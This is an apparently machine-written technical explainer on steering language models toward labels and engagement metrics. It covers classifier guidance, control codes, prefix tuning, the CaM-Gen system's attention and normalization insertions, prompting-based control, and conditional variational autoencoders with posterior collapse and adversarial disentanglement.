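# Steering language models toward a target outcome metric: auxiliary classifiers, causal-feature losses and the measurement of control

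## What steering toward a label or an outcome metric means

Steering a language model means getting it to write text with a property chosen in advance. The property can be a label, such as positive sentiment or sports as the topic, or an intended effect on readers, such as a long comment thread. Work on both is called controlled text generation, and the methods overlap considerably. Steering toward an effect is harder because it depends on people who have not read the text yet, whereas a label describes the text itself.

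### Language models and conditional generation

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In the textbook's illustration, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

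The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are whole words. A twelve-word German title, one of the textbook's examples, breaks into 27 tokens.

The model learns these probabilities in pretraining, where it predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) to make the token that came next a little more probable. Developers usually then train the model on instructions and human preferences, but its output is still a probability for every possible next token.

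Write x for a whole text and x₁, x₂, x₃ for its tokens. The model's probability for the text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, where the bar means "given":

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Steering adds one more item behind the bar, the target y:

p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) · p(x₂ | x₁, y) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, y) · …

Text drawn from p(x) resembles the training text in general, and conditioning on y = positive, written p(x | y = positive), makes it resemble the positive part of that text. This requires a usable estimate of each next-token probability given both the text so far and y. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) sets the problem up this way for a chatbot whose sentences should suit a learner's level, with y as the degree of difficulty.

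Bayes' rule gives another way to write the same quantity, and it explains why classifiers turn up all over this field:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". An ordinary language model supplies p(x), and a classifier estimates p(y | x), the chance that a given text belongs to class y. The rule also works one token at a time. Suppose that after "The film was" a model gives "dull" a probability of 0.3 and "great" 0.2, and that a classifier puts the chance of a positive review at 10% after "dull" and 90% after "great". The products are 0.03 and 0.18. With "positive" as the target, "great" is now six times as probable as "dull", although the unsteered model gave "dull" the higher probability. FUDGE, a 2021 method by Yang and Klein, works this way. Its classifier has to classify unfinished sentences, and *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* notes that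 this rules out off-the-shelf classifiers, which are designed for complete ones.

A typed prompt is also a condition. It sits at the start of the context, so every later token depends on it, and Jurafsky and Martin therefore treat prompting as conditional generation. The prompt "Write a positive review" is a value of y written in plain English. It works better the more strongly training has associated those words with a recognizable kind of text.

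### Attributes and outcome metrics

Some targets are attributes, meaning properties that a person or a program can check from the text alone. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) reviewed 110 papers that proposed a new model or control method and found that the most common targets were sentiment, topic and required keywords, which are all attributes. A string search can check for keywords. Sentiment requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes (of three that the study tested on Yelp reviews, the best was right 95% of the time and the worst 86%), but the text contains all the evidence needed to judge it.

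An outcome metric is a measured result of publishing the text, such as comments, clicks or sales. The news-data company Webz.io, formerly Webhose, sells records that carry both kinds of label. *Post Data Fields* (Webz.io, 2026) gives a sample record for an article about nervous US stock markets, with a sentiment of "negative", a reply count of 0 and a participant count of 1. A reader could work out the sentiment from the article, but not the reply count. The count would also soon have been out of date, because the company's crawler fetched the page less than twelve minutes after publication. The article might have had two hundred replies by the next day, but its sentiment would still have been negative.

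Whether an article "engaged" its readers also depends on where engagement is counted. Geva (2020), in *free dataset from news/message boards/blogs about CoronaVirus*, gives a sample record from a Webhose release for a Fox News article that had one participant and no replies, but 63 shares and seven comments on Facebook.

The American site Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same article by showing them to visitors at random. One article ran as "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." and also as "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" An editor told to pick the more positive headline could do so by reading them, since the first ends in agreement and the second in a complaint, but reading them would not show which one more people would click. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) reports that 1.20%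 of the people who saw the first headline clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for the second. When asked which would get more clicks, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 both chose the second.

Jung and An selected that pair partly because both models got it wrong, so it doesn't show how often the models are wrong. Qwen3-8B was right on 53.7% of all 2,892 test pairs and Opus 5.5 on 72.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. People may do no better, since *LOLA* (2024), which draws on the same Upworthy tests, reports that survey respondents did not significantly beat random guessing.

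Outcomes can still be predicted. The same 8-billion-parameter model reached 86.5% after Jung and An trained it on records of what readers clicked. But Upworthy's tests are a very favorable setting, because readers are randomly assigned headlines and only the wording varies, while the article and image stay the same. When Jung and An tried to predict how long people watch short videos, all predictions from text alone were close to chance.

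Outside an experiment, the count also reflects how many people saw the text. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers from the question-and-answer site Quora, its Chinese counterpart Zhihu, and Reddit. They ranked each answer only against other answers to the same question, because votes vary with exposure, site traffic and time. Then they asked language models to write answers for four levels of engagement. As the level rose, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step justification. Among the real answers, emotional appeal and memorable phrasing went with higher votes, and explicit reasoning went weakly with lower ones. The models therefore responded consistently to the instruction, but their changes did not match what voters tended to favor.

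"Write positively" describes the text, while "write what will draw many comments" describes a consequence and leaves the writer to work out what text would produce it. In the notation above, p(y | x) is close to 0 or 1 for most texts when y is an attribute, but often somewhere in between when y is an outcome, since the same article can do well on one site and badly on another. When y is "many comments", p(x | y) includes texts that drew comments because of a prominent spot on the home page or a slow news day. A generator that imitates texts from this distribution may copy features that had nothing to do with the number of comments.

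### CaM-Gen: the task and the data

Goyal, Paneri and colleagues (2020), at Adobe Research and the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, built *CaM-Gen* ("causally-aware metric-guided text generation") to steer toward outcomes of this kind and to deal with that last problem. The system takes a topic, some keywords and a target level of engagement, and writes a news article intended to reach that level. They used two kinds of generator, GPT-2 and a conditional variational autoencoder. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. The autoencoder draws a hidden random vector and decodes it into text.

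CaM-Gen is a small, older system built on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Jurafsky and Martin put today's model families at anywhere from under a billion parameters to many trillions, and current practice relies on prompting or fine-tuning far larger models than CaM-Gen's. CaM-Gen is a good worked example because it has all the parts in one place and is small enough that one can see what each part does. Performance also depends on more than size. In Jung and An's runs, a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on clicks predicted winning headlines better than any of the leading models they only prompted. In Lorandi and Belz's comparison, a system built on GPT-2 produced the requested sentiment 92.6% of the time, against 90.7% for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMa2 with a plain instruction. LLaMa2 dates from 2023, though, so that narrow gap is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

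The articles come from two collections, one of which is a Webhose release of 410,120 news entries mentioning the coronavirus. Goyal and colleagues kept English articles with more than 30 and fewer than 5,000 words and dropped those with almost no participation, which left 39,192. They considered Facebook comments as a metric, but fewer than about 12,000 entries had any. They chose participation and replies instead, which a second Webz.io page, *Post Data Fields* (2026), defines as the numbers of participants and replies in a discussion.

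The other collection has 9,403 *New York Times* articles, with comments and upvotes as the metrics. It draws on a public dataset of more than two million reader comments from January to May 2017 and January to April 2018, along with the articles they responded to (Bilev, 2018). Bilev describes upvotes as votes that readers give to comments, so an article's upvote count is presumably the total across its comments.

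Goyal and colleagues divided each metric into three classes. The target y given to the generator is one of these classes, rather than a particular number of comments.

| Collection | Outcome metric | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webhose (39,192 articles) | Participation | 20,482 | 9,181 | 9,529 |
| Webhose (39,192 articles) | Replies | 20,440 | 9,262 | 9,490 |
| New York Times (9,403 articles) | Comments | 3,160 | 3,075 | 3,168 |
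| New York Times (9,403 articles) | Upvotes | 3,122 | 3,126 | 3,155 |

On Webhose the cut-points are 2 and 21 for participation, and 2 and 32 for replies. The paper describes a filter that keeps only articles with more than one participant, but gives a range that starts at one. Either way, "low" participation means two people at most. The top class is much wider. Reply counts run up to 5,751, with a mean of about 130 and a standard deviation of about 447. An article with 40 replies and one with 5,000 both count as "high", so a generator could hit that target with text suited to either.

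The Webhose classes are also uneven. On each metric, just over 52% of the articles are low, so a classifier that always predicted "low" would be right just over half the time. The *Times* classes each hold about a third of the articles, which suggests that the researchers chose the cutoffs to make the classes equal.

CaM-Gen has four parts. The first is the target input, which supplies "low", "medium" or "high" to the generator; in the GPT-2 version it starts as a marker in front of the text. The second is an auxiliary classifier, which Goyal and colleagues trained on the engagement that past articles received. Its score for a generated text becomes part of the training signal. The third is a set of causal features, which are measurable properties such as word count or the number of verbs. For each feature, the researchers estimated how far the metric would move if that feature alone changed,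 and they trained the generator to account for the features with a large enough effect. The fourth is the evaluation of the finished text. Control is measured by whether a classifier assigns an article to the requested class, and quality is measured by perplexity, ROUGE and BLEURT. An article therefore counts as "high" when the classifier predicts many comments, regardless of how many readers would actually write.

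## Giving a transformer its target

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, adds another vector that marks the token's position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. The last layer's output determines the next-token probabilities. A target such as "high" can enter as an extra input before the text or as a change to what the layers calculate.

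### Markers and learned prefixes

The simplest method is to put a label in front of every training text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters this way on 140 gigabytes of text. They called the labels control codes and took most of them from the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular forum on Reddit. Given the opening "A knife" and the code Horror, the model wrote about a scream and a spider. With the code Reviews, it wrote that the knife did its job well and added a rating of 4.0. Users could also combine codes, for example by following Reviews with the rating they wanted.

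A control code requires no change to the transformer because it is another token with its own embedding. Its meaning comes from what the training texts labeled with it have in common, so Reviews stands for the way people write Amazon reviews, including star ratings. When Lorandi and Belz asked for one of four topics, CTRL produced the right one only 40.6% of the time. The test put CTRL at a disadvantage because it has no code for world news and its Fitness code had to stand in for sports.

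The thing in front of the text doesn't have to be a word. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, put a short series of trainable vectors there and left the language model's own parameters alone. As *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) sets out the method, training looks for the prefix M that makes the example texts most probable:

maximize over M: Σ log p(xᵢ | M, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

These vectors need not match the embedding of any real word, so training can adjust them freely. Li and Liang trained 0.1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning does, matching its results when data was plentiful and beating them when it was scarce. One copy of the model can serve many targets, with a small prefix for each. When data is scarce, however, the result depends more on the prefix's starting values than it does with prompts made of real words. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, a GPT-2 system with learned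 prefixes scored 84.3%.

A plain English command can also replace the marker. Zhang, Glass and He (2022), in *PCFG-based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, fine-tuned one small GPT-2 with a new vector for each label and another with written commands, such as a request for a news report about sports. Accuracy on news topics was 93.3% with commands and 90.7% with label vectors. On five levels of review sentiment, it was 63.7% with commands and 64.4% with label vectors. The choice between them therefore mattered little as long as the labels stayed the same. The advantage of commands is that they can name an option that was missing from training, for which a new label vector would just be random numbers.

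### CaM-Gen's three insertions

Goyal and colleagues considered a marker in front of the text too weak, especially when texts with the same target vary a lot, as they may in the very wide "high" class for replies. They therefore borrowed three designs from *Style Example-Guided Text Generation using Generative Adversarial Transformers* (Zeng, Shoeybi and Liu, 2020), whose system compresses the style of an example passage into one vector and writes a new passage in that style. CaM-Gen replaces the style vector with the engagement class y.

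One design turns y into a vector of the same length as the token embeddings and adds it to every token's embedding and position vector, so the target is present from the first layer. The CaM-Gen paper is inconsistent about this step. Its main description includes the addition, but its training notes describe a marker placed before the text "to keep the input layer unchanged". The program then uses the marker to set the other two insertions.

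The next insertion is in attention, the step that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, a layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update the token at position t, it multiplies that token's query with the key of each token up to and including t, which gives a score for each. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the values:

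weight of token i = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

new vector at t = Σᵢ (weight of token i) · vᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The usual shorthand for all positions at once is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The attention query normally comes from the token at position t. CaM-Gen replaces it with an affine function of the target, qₜ = ηₜ(y), which multiplies y by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector. If the query for "low" gives three tokens in a sentence scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the query for "high" gives them 0, 1 and 2, the attention weights reverse and the later layers receive a different summary of the same sentence.

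In an ordinary layer, "the" and "virus" produce different queries, so they draw on different parts of the sentence. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the query depends only on the style and the layer, so an earlier token gets the same score at every later position. The current token still affects the output through its own key and value, and through a shortcut that adds the layer's input to its output.

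The remaining insertion is in layer normalization, which rescales each vector to keep its numbers in a workable range. For a vector ν whose numbers have mean μ and standard deviation σ:

LayerNorm(ν) = γ · (ν − μ)/σ + β

The scale γ and the bias β are learned, and in an ordinary transformer they are the same for every text. Layer normalization can erase a target. Before scale and bias are applied, it turns the vector (1, 2, 3) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If the target adds 5 to every number, the vector becomes (6, 7, 8), which normalizes to the same result. Doubling every number would also leave the result unchanged.

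An uneven change remains after normalization. For example, adding 5 to the first number alone gives (6, 2, 3), which becomes (1.37, −0.98, −0.39). Goyal and colleagues' claim that normalization would "wash away" the target is therefore only partly true of a transformer. They took the argument from research on image generation, where some kinds of normalization average over all the positions in an image and so remove a label that is the same at every position.

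CaM-Gen's remedy is to make the scale and bias depend on the target:

γ(y) · (ν − μ)/σ + β(y)

The target now enters after the subtraction and division, so that step can't remove it, and it enters again at every later normalization. Zeng and colleagues' network has 16 layers with two normalizations each, so the target enters at 32 points.

Zeng and colleagues compared these three designs with a fourth, in which the style vector is added before the text as an extra token, and normalization worked best. In a test with 21 styles, people picked the right style category for a passage 69% of the time. For a baseline with a CTRL-style label token, they did so 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. The researchers suspected that the label had little effect on the baseline's output.

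However, the place of entry can't explain the whole gain. The design with the style vector in front also beat the label token, although both put the target in the same place. The rest of the gain most likely came from the style vector, which carries far more detail than a bare label. CaM-Gen has only three classes, so it adopts the entry points without the richer signal.

### What the language-modeling loss teaches

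Goyal and colleagues first trained the modified GPT-2 with a single loss:

L_G = E[ −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, y) ]

Here x is a real article, y is the engagement class that article reached, and E is the average over the training articles. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.25, that token adds 1.39 to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the parameters, including those that produce η, γ and β, to reduce the loss.

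The generator therefore learns to imitate articles that reached the class. It generates no text during this training, so L_G has no term that penalizes it for later responding to "high" with an article typical of the "low" class. The metric loss is meant to add that penalty.

L_G also gives the model little incentive to use y. A choice among three classes carries at most log 3, or about 1.10, nats of information, so knowing the class can't lower the average loss per article by more than that, however long the article is. If an article has 500 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of about 1 in 20, the total loss is about 1,500, and perfect use of the target would lower it by less than 0.1%. The model can achieve nearly all of that reduction when the target is sentiment, but less when it is an outcome metric such as comments.

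The following comparison gives control accuracies in percent. The baseline is a GPT-2 that Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned with only a marker in front of the text.

| Outcome metric | Marker only | Insertions, trained with L_G | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation (Webhose) | 51.93 | 59.94 | 8.01 |
| Replies (Webhose) | 51.79 | 59.87 | 8.08 |
| Comments (New York Times) | 37.24 | 49.85 | 12.61 |
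| Upvotes (New York Times) | 39.49 | 46.02 | 6.53 |

The insertions helped on all four metrics, as measured by evaluation classifiers that are about 80% accurate. The researchers didn't test the insertions separately, so these figures don't show whether attention or normalization was responsible for the improvement. The Webhose baselines are also suspiciously close to 52%, the share of "low" articles in the data. If the requested targets followed the same proportions, a generator that ignored the target and always wrote "low" articles would have scored about as well as those baselines.

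Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that feeding the target in at good points in the network is not enough without feedback on the output. Their full system had a style score of 27.90 on the 21-style data. Without the training term that checks whether a generated passage matches the requested style, the score fell to 5.40, even though the style was still inserted through the normalization layers. Removing instead the term that kept the generator close to an ordinary GPT-2 raised the score to 51.16.

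### Asking in words

Instruction-tuned models need none of these methods to produce a simple attribute. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared prompting with activation steering, which changes a model's internal vectors while it writes, typically by adding a fixed vector for the desired property. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on increasingly specific targets, such as showing enthusiasm, then adding celebratory emphasis, then using the word "hooray". A judge model rated each response from 0 to 4 on how well it met the target, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings.

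On Gemma-2-9B, a plain prompt averaged 3.10 and the best activation method 2.56, compared with 0.81 without steering. At the most detailed level, prompts stayed around 3, while the best activation method fell to 1.72 and the other two fell to almost zero. This makes sense because a prompt can contain the word "hooray".

Prompts are less reliable when the target is a matter of degree. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters, which wrote each text at five levels of a quality such as humor. GPT-4.1 ranked the results by comparing them in pairs, and the researchers calculated how well its ranking matched the requested order, with 1 as a perfect match. For humor in stories, the models averaged between 0.81 and 0.95. Clarity was harder, and Llama 3.2-11B scored −0.02 for clarity in written arguments, no better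 than random order.

Five texts that differ only slightly would still score 1 if the judge ranked them in the correct order, so the score does not measure how wide their range is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, measured the range directly by giving Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and having another model rate the output on the same scale. Each extra point requested raised the rating by only 0.32 of a point. *SENSESHIFT* (2026) reports the same compression in stories by GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, whose "very negative" endings were barely more negative than its "negative" ones.

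Zhang, Liu and colleagues got a wider range by running the model with and without the phrase in question and amplifying the difference:

log p(token) = log p(without) + λ · [log p(with) − log p(without)]

The method then rescales the result so the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose "funny" in the prompt doubles a word's probability. At λ = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and at λ = 3 the word's weight is multiplied by eight. The method raised the response to 0.61 points for each point requested. Its practical benefit was modest. In a trial with 12 people, those using sliders built on it met an average of 3.61 of four writing goals, compared with 3.31 for ordinary prompting.

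Errors are largest for numerical targets. Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini, Grok-4.1-fast and Gemini-3-flash for passages of a given length and reading level. Length was off by only 7% to 12%, helped by a system that adjusted the requested word count to offset a known bias and tried again if a passage missed its target. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) tested smaller Qwen and Llama models without these corrections and found that errors grow with the length of the text.

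Reading level fell in the requested band 21% to 32% of the time. Passages for the two easiest levels were about two or three school grades too easy, and those for the two hardest were roughly nine to twelve grades too hard. Some of this error may come from different definitions of reading level, since the score averages four readability formulas and a model can write difficult prose without matching any of them.

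Zhou and colleagues then had a program measure each text and request small edits until its score fell within the band. This worked in 92.5% to 98.8% of runs. The program was optimizing the same number that defined success, so the result shows that feedback can control a readability score. The study didn't test whether people found the passages easier or harder.

Attributes are also harder to control in combination, mostly when the prompt asks for a degree of each. In Labroo and colleagues' story task, Llama's humor score fell from 0.81 to 0.36 when the prompt also set a level of persuasiveness. Gemma 3-12B's clarity score fell from 0.92 to 0.35 when the prompt also set politeness, while Qwen3-14B's humor score hardly moved. Broad labels seem to combine more easily. When Lorandi and Belz asked LLaMa2 for a sentiment and a topic together, it got the sentiment right 87.6% of the time, the topic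 55.7% and both 48.4%. If neither request affected the other, it would get both right 48.8% of the time. The system with learned prefixes combined them less well, with topic accuracy falling from 82.7% to 64.9% when sentiment was added.

Changing one attribute of a text can also change others unintentionally. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that Llama 3.3-70B changed a text's formality when asked to change only its reading difficulty, and that such side effects were barely smaller in larger or newer models. Steering inside the network has the same problem. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) used vectors to make Llama 2 less sycophantic, and its warmth score dropped from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding a warmth vector raised the score only to 30, but it reached 43 when they mathematically separated the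 sycophancy and warmth directions.

Most of these tests used small or older models, so the best models of late 2026 may well make smaller errors. But the targets in these tests all have names in ordinary English, whereas CaM-Gen's "high participation" is defined by a cut-point of 21 participants in one collection of pandemic news. A prompt can state that number, but a model learns little in pretraining that would connect it with a way of writing. Fine-tuning with L_G teaches the model this connection from the engagement records, along with the accidental correlations in them.

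## Conditional variational autoencoders with attribute discriminators

CaM-Gen's other generator, the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), draws its random vector z before generating any text. The vector works as a rough plan for the whole sentence, and the model generates each token given z, the target and the preceding tokens.

In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) uses a movie-review generator to explain the appeal of a hidden variable. An ordinary transformer has no step that sets whether a review will be positive. Its first few words happen to lean positive or negative, the later words follow them, and an ambiguous early word can send the rest off course. A model with a hidden variable can set the review's sentiment with one random draw before it writes anything.

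### How the hidden vector works

A plain variational autoencoder (VAE) has no target. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, built one for sentences out of two small recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time. The encoder reads a real sentence x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every number in z. The program then draws

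z = μ + σ · ε

where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The decoder receives z and has to reproduce the sentence. Because the noise is a separate ingredient, training can work out how a change in μ or σ would have changed the result, and so it can adjust both networks together.

When the program writes new text, it has no sentence to encode, so it draws z from the standard normal distribution and runs only the decoder. This distribution is called the prior, p(z), because it describes z before anyone has seen a sentence. The encoder's output, q(z|x), approximates the posterior, which is the distribution of z given the sentence x.

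The noise also keeps the space between sentences usable. An ordinary autoencoder stores each sentence as a point, and when Bowman and colleagues decoded points between two stored sentences, they got strings such as "horses the favorite any animal". A VAE stores each sentence as a region and pulls the regions toward the prior, so most draws from the prior decode into plausible text.

### The lower bound

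Training should make the real sentences probable. A sentence's probability is an average over every possible z:

p(x) = ∫ p(x|z) p(z) dz

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural decoder, and random draws from the prior would almost never fit a particular sentence. The encoder helps by proposing values of z that do fit. For any encoder, the following holds exactly:

log p(x) = E[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

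E is the average over draws of z from the encoder. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log q − log p over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The equation follows from p(x) = p(x,z)/p(z|x), which holds for every z.

The last term contains the true posterior p(z|x), which is unknown, but the term can't be negative. Dropping it leaves a lower bound, and writing p(x,z) as p(x|z)p(z) puts the bound in its usual form:

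log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder gives the original sentence a high probability given the encoder's z. The KL term penalizes the encoder for putting information about the sentence into z. For each number in z, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is 0 if the encoder returns the prior and 0.82 if it returns a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

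If z is a fair coin flip, and the decoder gives a sentence a probability of 0.08 on heads and 0.02 on tails, the sentence's overall probability is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00.

| Encoder's probability of heads | Reconstruction | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3.22 | 0 | −3.22 |
| 0.8 | −2.80 | 0.19 | −3.00 |
| 1 | −2.53 | 0.69 | −3.22 |

The bound equals the log-likelihood when the encoder assigns heads its true posterior probability of 0.8. An encoder that assigns heads probability 1 gets the best reconstruction term, but its larger KL penalty outweighs that gain.

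### CaM-Gen's non-causal version

Goyal and colleagues use their CVAE to write the next sentence x from the context c (the preceding sentences) and the target y. One recurrent network encodes each context sentence as a 300-dimensional vector, a second combines these into a 600-dimensional context vector, and the decoder has a single layer of 400 units.

The prior for z is now p(z|c,y), so the distribution from which the program draws its plan depends on both the context and the target. The model also has a prior for the engagement class, p(y|c), which predicts the class from the context alone. Two recognition networks play the encoder's part. One estimates the class from the sentence and its context, q(y|x,c), and the other estimates z once it has a class, q(z|x,c,y). Together they give

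q(z,y|x,c) = q(z|x,c,y) · q(y|x,c)

The paper's appendix prints q(z,y|x,c) and q(z|x,c,y) in each other's places, but the bound at the end of its derivation is correct. The steps are the same as before, with the pair (z,y) in place of z and everything conditional on c:

log p(x|c) ≥ E[log p(x|c,z,y)] − E[KL(q(z|x,c,y) ‖ p(z|c,y))] − KL(q(y|x,c) ‖ p(y|c))

The first average is over z and y, and the second is over y. Training should maximize the right-hand side, so a program that minimizes a loss has to use its negative.

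The reconstruction term serves the same purpose as the language-modeling loss L_G in the GPT-2 version. The middle term brings the z inferred from a real sentence close to the z that the program would draw for the same context and class. Goyal and colleagues say the last term makes the text adhere to the target, and compare it to the metric loss in the GPT-2 version.

That comparison is too favorable. The last term compares two predictions about a real article, one made with the next sentence and one without it. Like L_G, it involves no generated text, so it can't penalize a generated sentence that misses the target. The bound also averages over the classes that the recognition network predicts, so the class an article actually reached can enter only through that network's training.

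### Two ways to lose control

In the coin example, suppose a different decoder gives the sentence a probability of 0.05 on both heads and tails. The encoder can then return the prior, which makes the KL term 0. Reconstruction is −3.00, so the bound is also −3.00, the same as in the best row of the table. A meaningful z therefore does not by itself raise the bound. A sufficiently powerful decoder can match any distribution of texts one token at a time, without a hidden variable.

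This failure is posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the prior for every sentence and the decoder ignores z. Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all straightforward training runs ended this way. Early in training, z is mostly noise but the preceding words are already useful, so the decoder learns to depend on the words. z then has almost no effect on the reconstruction, so training has no signal for improving the encoder.

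Their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, support this explanation. With the preceding words available, the VAE had a test loss of 101, compared with 100 for an ordinary recurrent model, and the KL term made up only 2 of the 101. When the researchers withheld the preceding words from both decoders, the hidden vector became useful. The VAE's loss was then 125, with a KL term of 15, while the ordinary model's was 135.

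Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that collapse is more than a training accident and derive a threshold for it. Collapse occurs when the variance assumed by the decoder exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. A text decoder outputs token probabilities and has no such variance, so the threshold doesn't apply directly to CaM-Gen.

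A CVAE can still steer text after collapse. If the decoder stops using z but still uses y, the model becomes an ordinary conditional language model, much like a transformer with a marker in front of the text. CaM-Gen does lose one of the routes by which the target affects the text, because its prior over z depends on the target.

A decoder can also ignore the target because z already carries it. During training, the encoder receives the real review, so if the review calls a film terrible, z can record that and the label "negative" adds nothing. When a user later asks for a positive review, the decoder still follows z. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in an image model meant to add glasses or a smile to a photograph, where changing the label had no effect without an extra constraint.

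This danger is serious when the prior for z is the same for every target, since z and y can then conflict. It is smaller when the prior depends on y, as in CaM-Gen, because the program can draw a z that suits the target.

### Getting the decoder to use z

Bowman and colleagues' main remedy was KL annealing, which multiplies the KL term by a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1. This let the encoder put information into z without penalty until the decoder had learned to use it. They also weakened the decoder by replacing some of the preceding words with an unknown-word token. Without these two measures, the KL term reliably fell to zero.

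Two other remedies address the same trade-off. *Learning Discourse-level Diversity for Neural Dialog Models using Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Zhao, Zhao and Eskenazi, 2017) adds a "bag-of-words" loss, which trains the model to predict from z which words a reply contains, regardless of their order. Free bits, or KL thresholding, stops rewarding reductions in the KL term below a chosen level λ.

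Letting z carry more information about the sentence can make a VAE worse at predicting text. Li, Gao and colleagues (2020) tested several values of λ in *Optimus*, a VAE built from two pretrained transformers. On the Penn Treebank, raising λ from 0.05 to 1 increased the information z carried from 3.78 to 8.18, but perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 23.6 to 35.5.

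Fleuret shows both extremes in a small experiment. The model had to write lines of 64 characters, mostly underscores, with one letter repeated eight times at a random position and some scattered exclamation marks. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit of hidden information per token, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. At 1/8 of a bit, z held the position of the repeated letter, which is what a useful plan should contain. At one bit, it also held the exclamation marks. At eight bits, the encoder copied the whole line into z. The decoder had learned little by itself and wrote garbled lines when z came from the prior.

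Researchers have not settled what causes posterior collapse or how to prevent it. *λ-VAE* (2026) still treats it as a common failure and proposes a new explanation and another remedy.

### Removing the target from z

Lample and colleagues dealt with the ignored label by adding an adversary, a classifier that tries to predict y from z. Training alternates between two steps. One improves the adversary, and the other changes the encoder so that the adversary gets the label wrong while the decoder can still rebuild the image. For a label with two values, 0 and 1, the loss for the encoder and decoder is

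reconstruction error − λ · log P(1 − y | z)

P is the adversary's probability and λ is the weight of the adversarial term. If the adversary gives the wrong label a probability of 0.1, the second part is 2.30λ, and at 0.5 it falls to 0.69λ. Once z no longer shows whether the person wears glasses, the decoder has to get that information from the label. A large λ also removes other details and blurs the image, so Lample and colleagues started it at 0 and raised it slowly over 500,000 training steps. They found this schedule critical.

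In *Control, Generate, Augment*, Russo, Hollenstein and colleagues (2020) applied this design to text, using sentences of at most 20 tokens. They combined the adversary with KL annealing, a word-dropout rate that rose and fell in cycles, and a loss that kept z stable when the model re-encoded its own output. A classifier detected the requested sentiment in 91.1% of generated Yelp sentences and 90.0% of generated movie-review sentences.

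Two people then checked 120 Yelp sentences written for a chosen sentiment, tense and grammatical number. All three attributes were right in 97 sentences, but only 79 sentences were grammatical, complete and coherent. The researchers also tested versions without the cyclical word-hiding and the stability loss, which scored up to six points lower on sentiment. They kept the adversary in every version, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

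An adversary's failure to find the attribute doesn't prove that the attribute is gone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets and used an adversary to keep the author's race out of its internal vectors. The adversary's final accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as guessing. A new classifier with the same design, trained on the finished vectors, reached 56.0%, and on another task it reached 63.1%. Without adversarial training the figures were 64.5% and 71.5%, so the method removed only some of the information.

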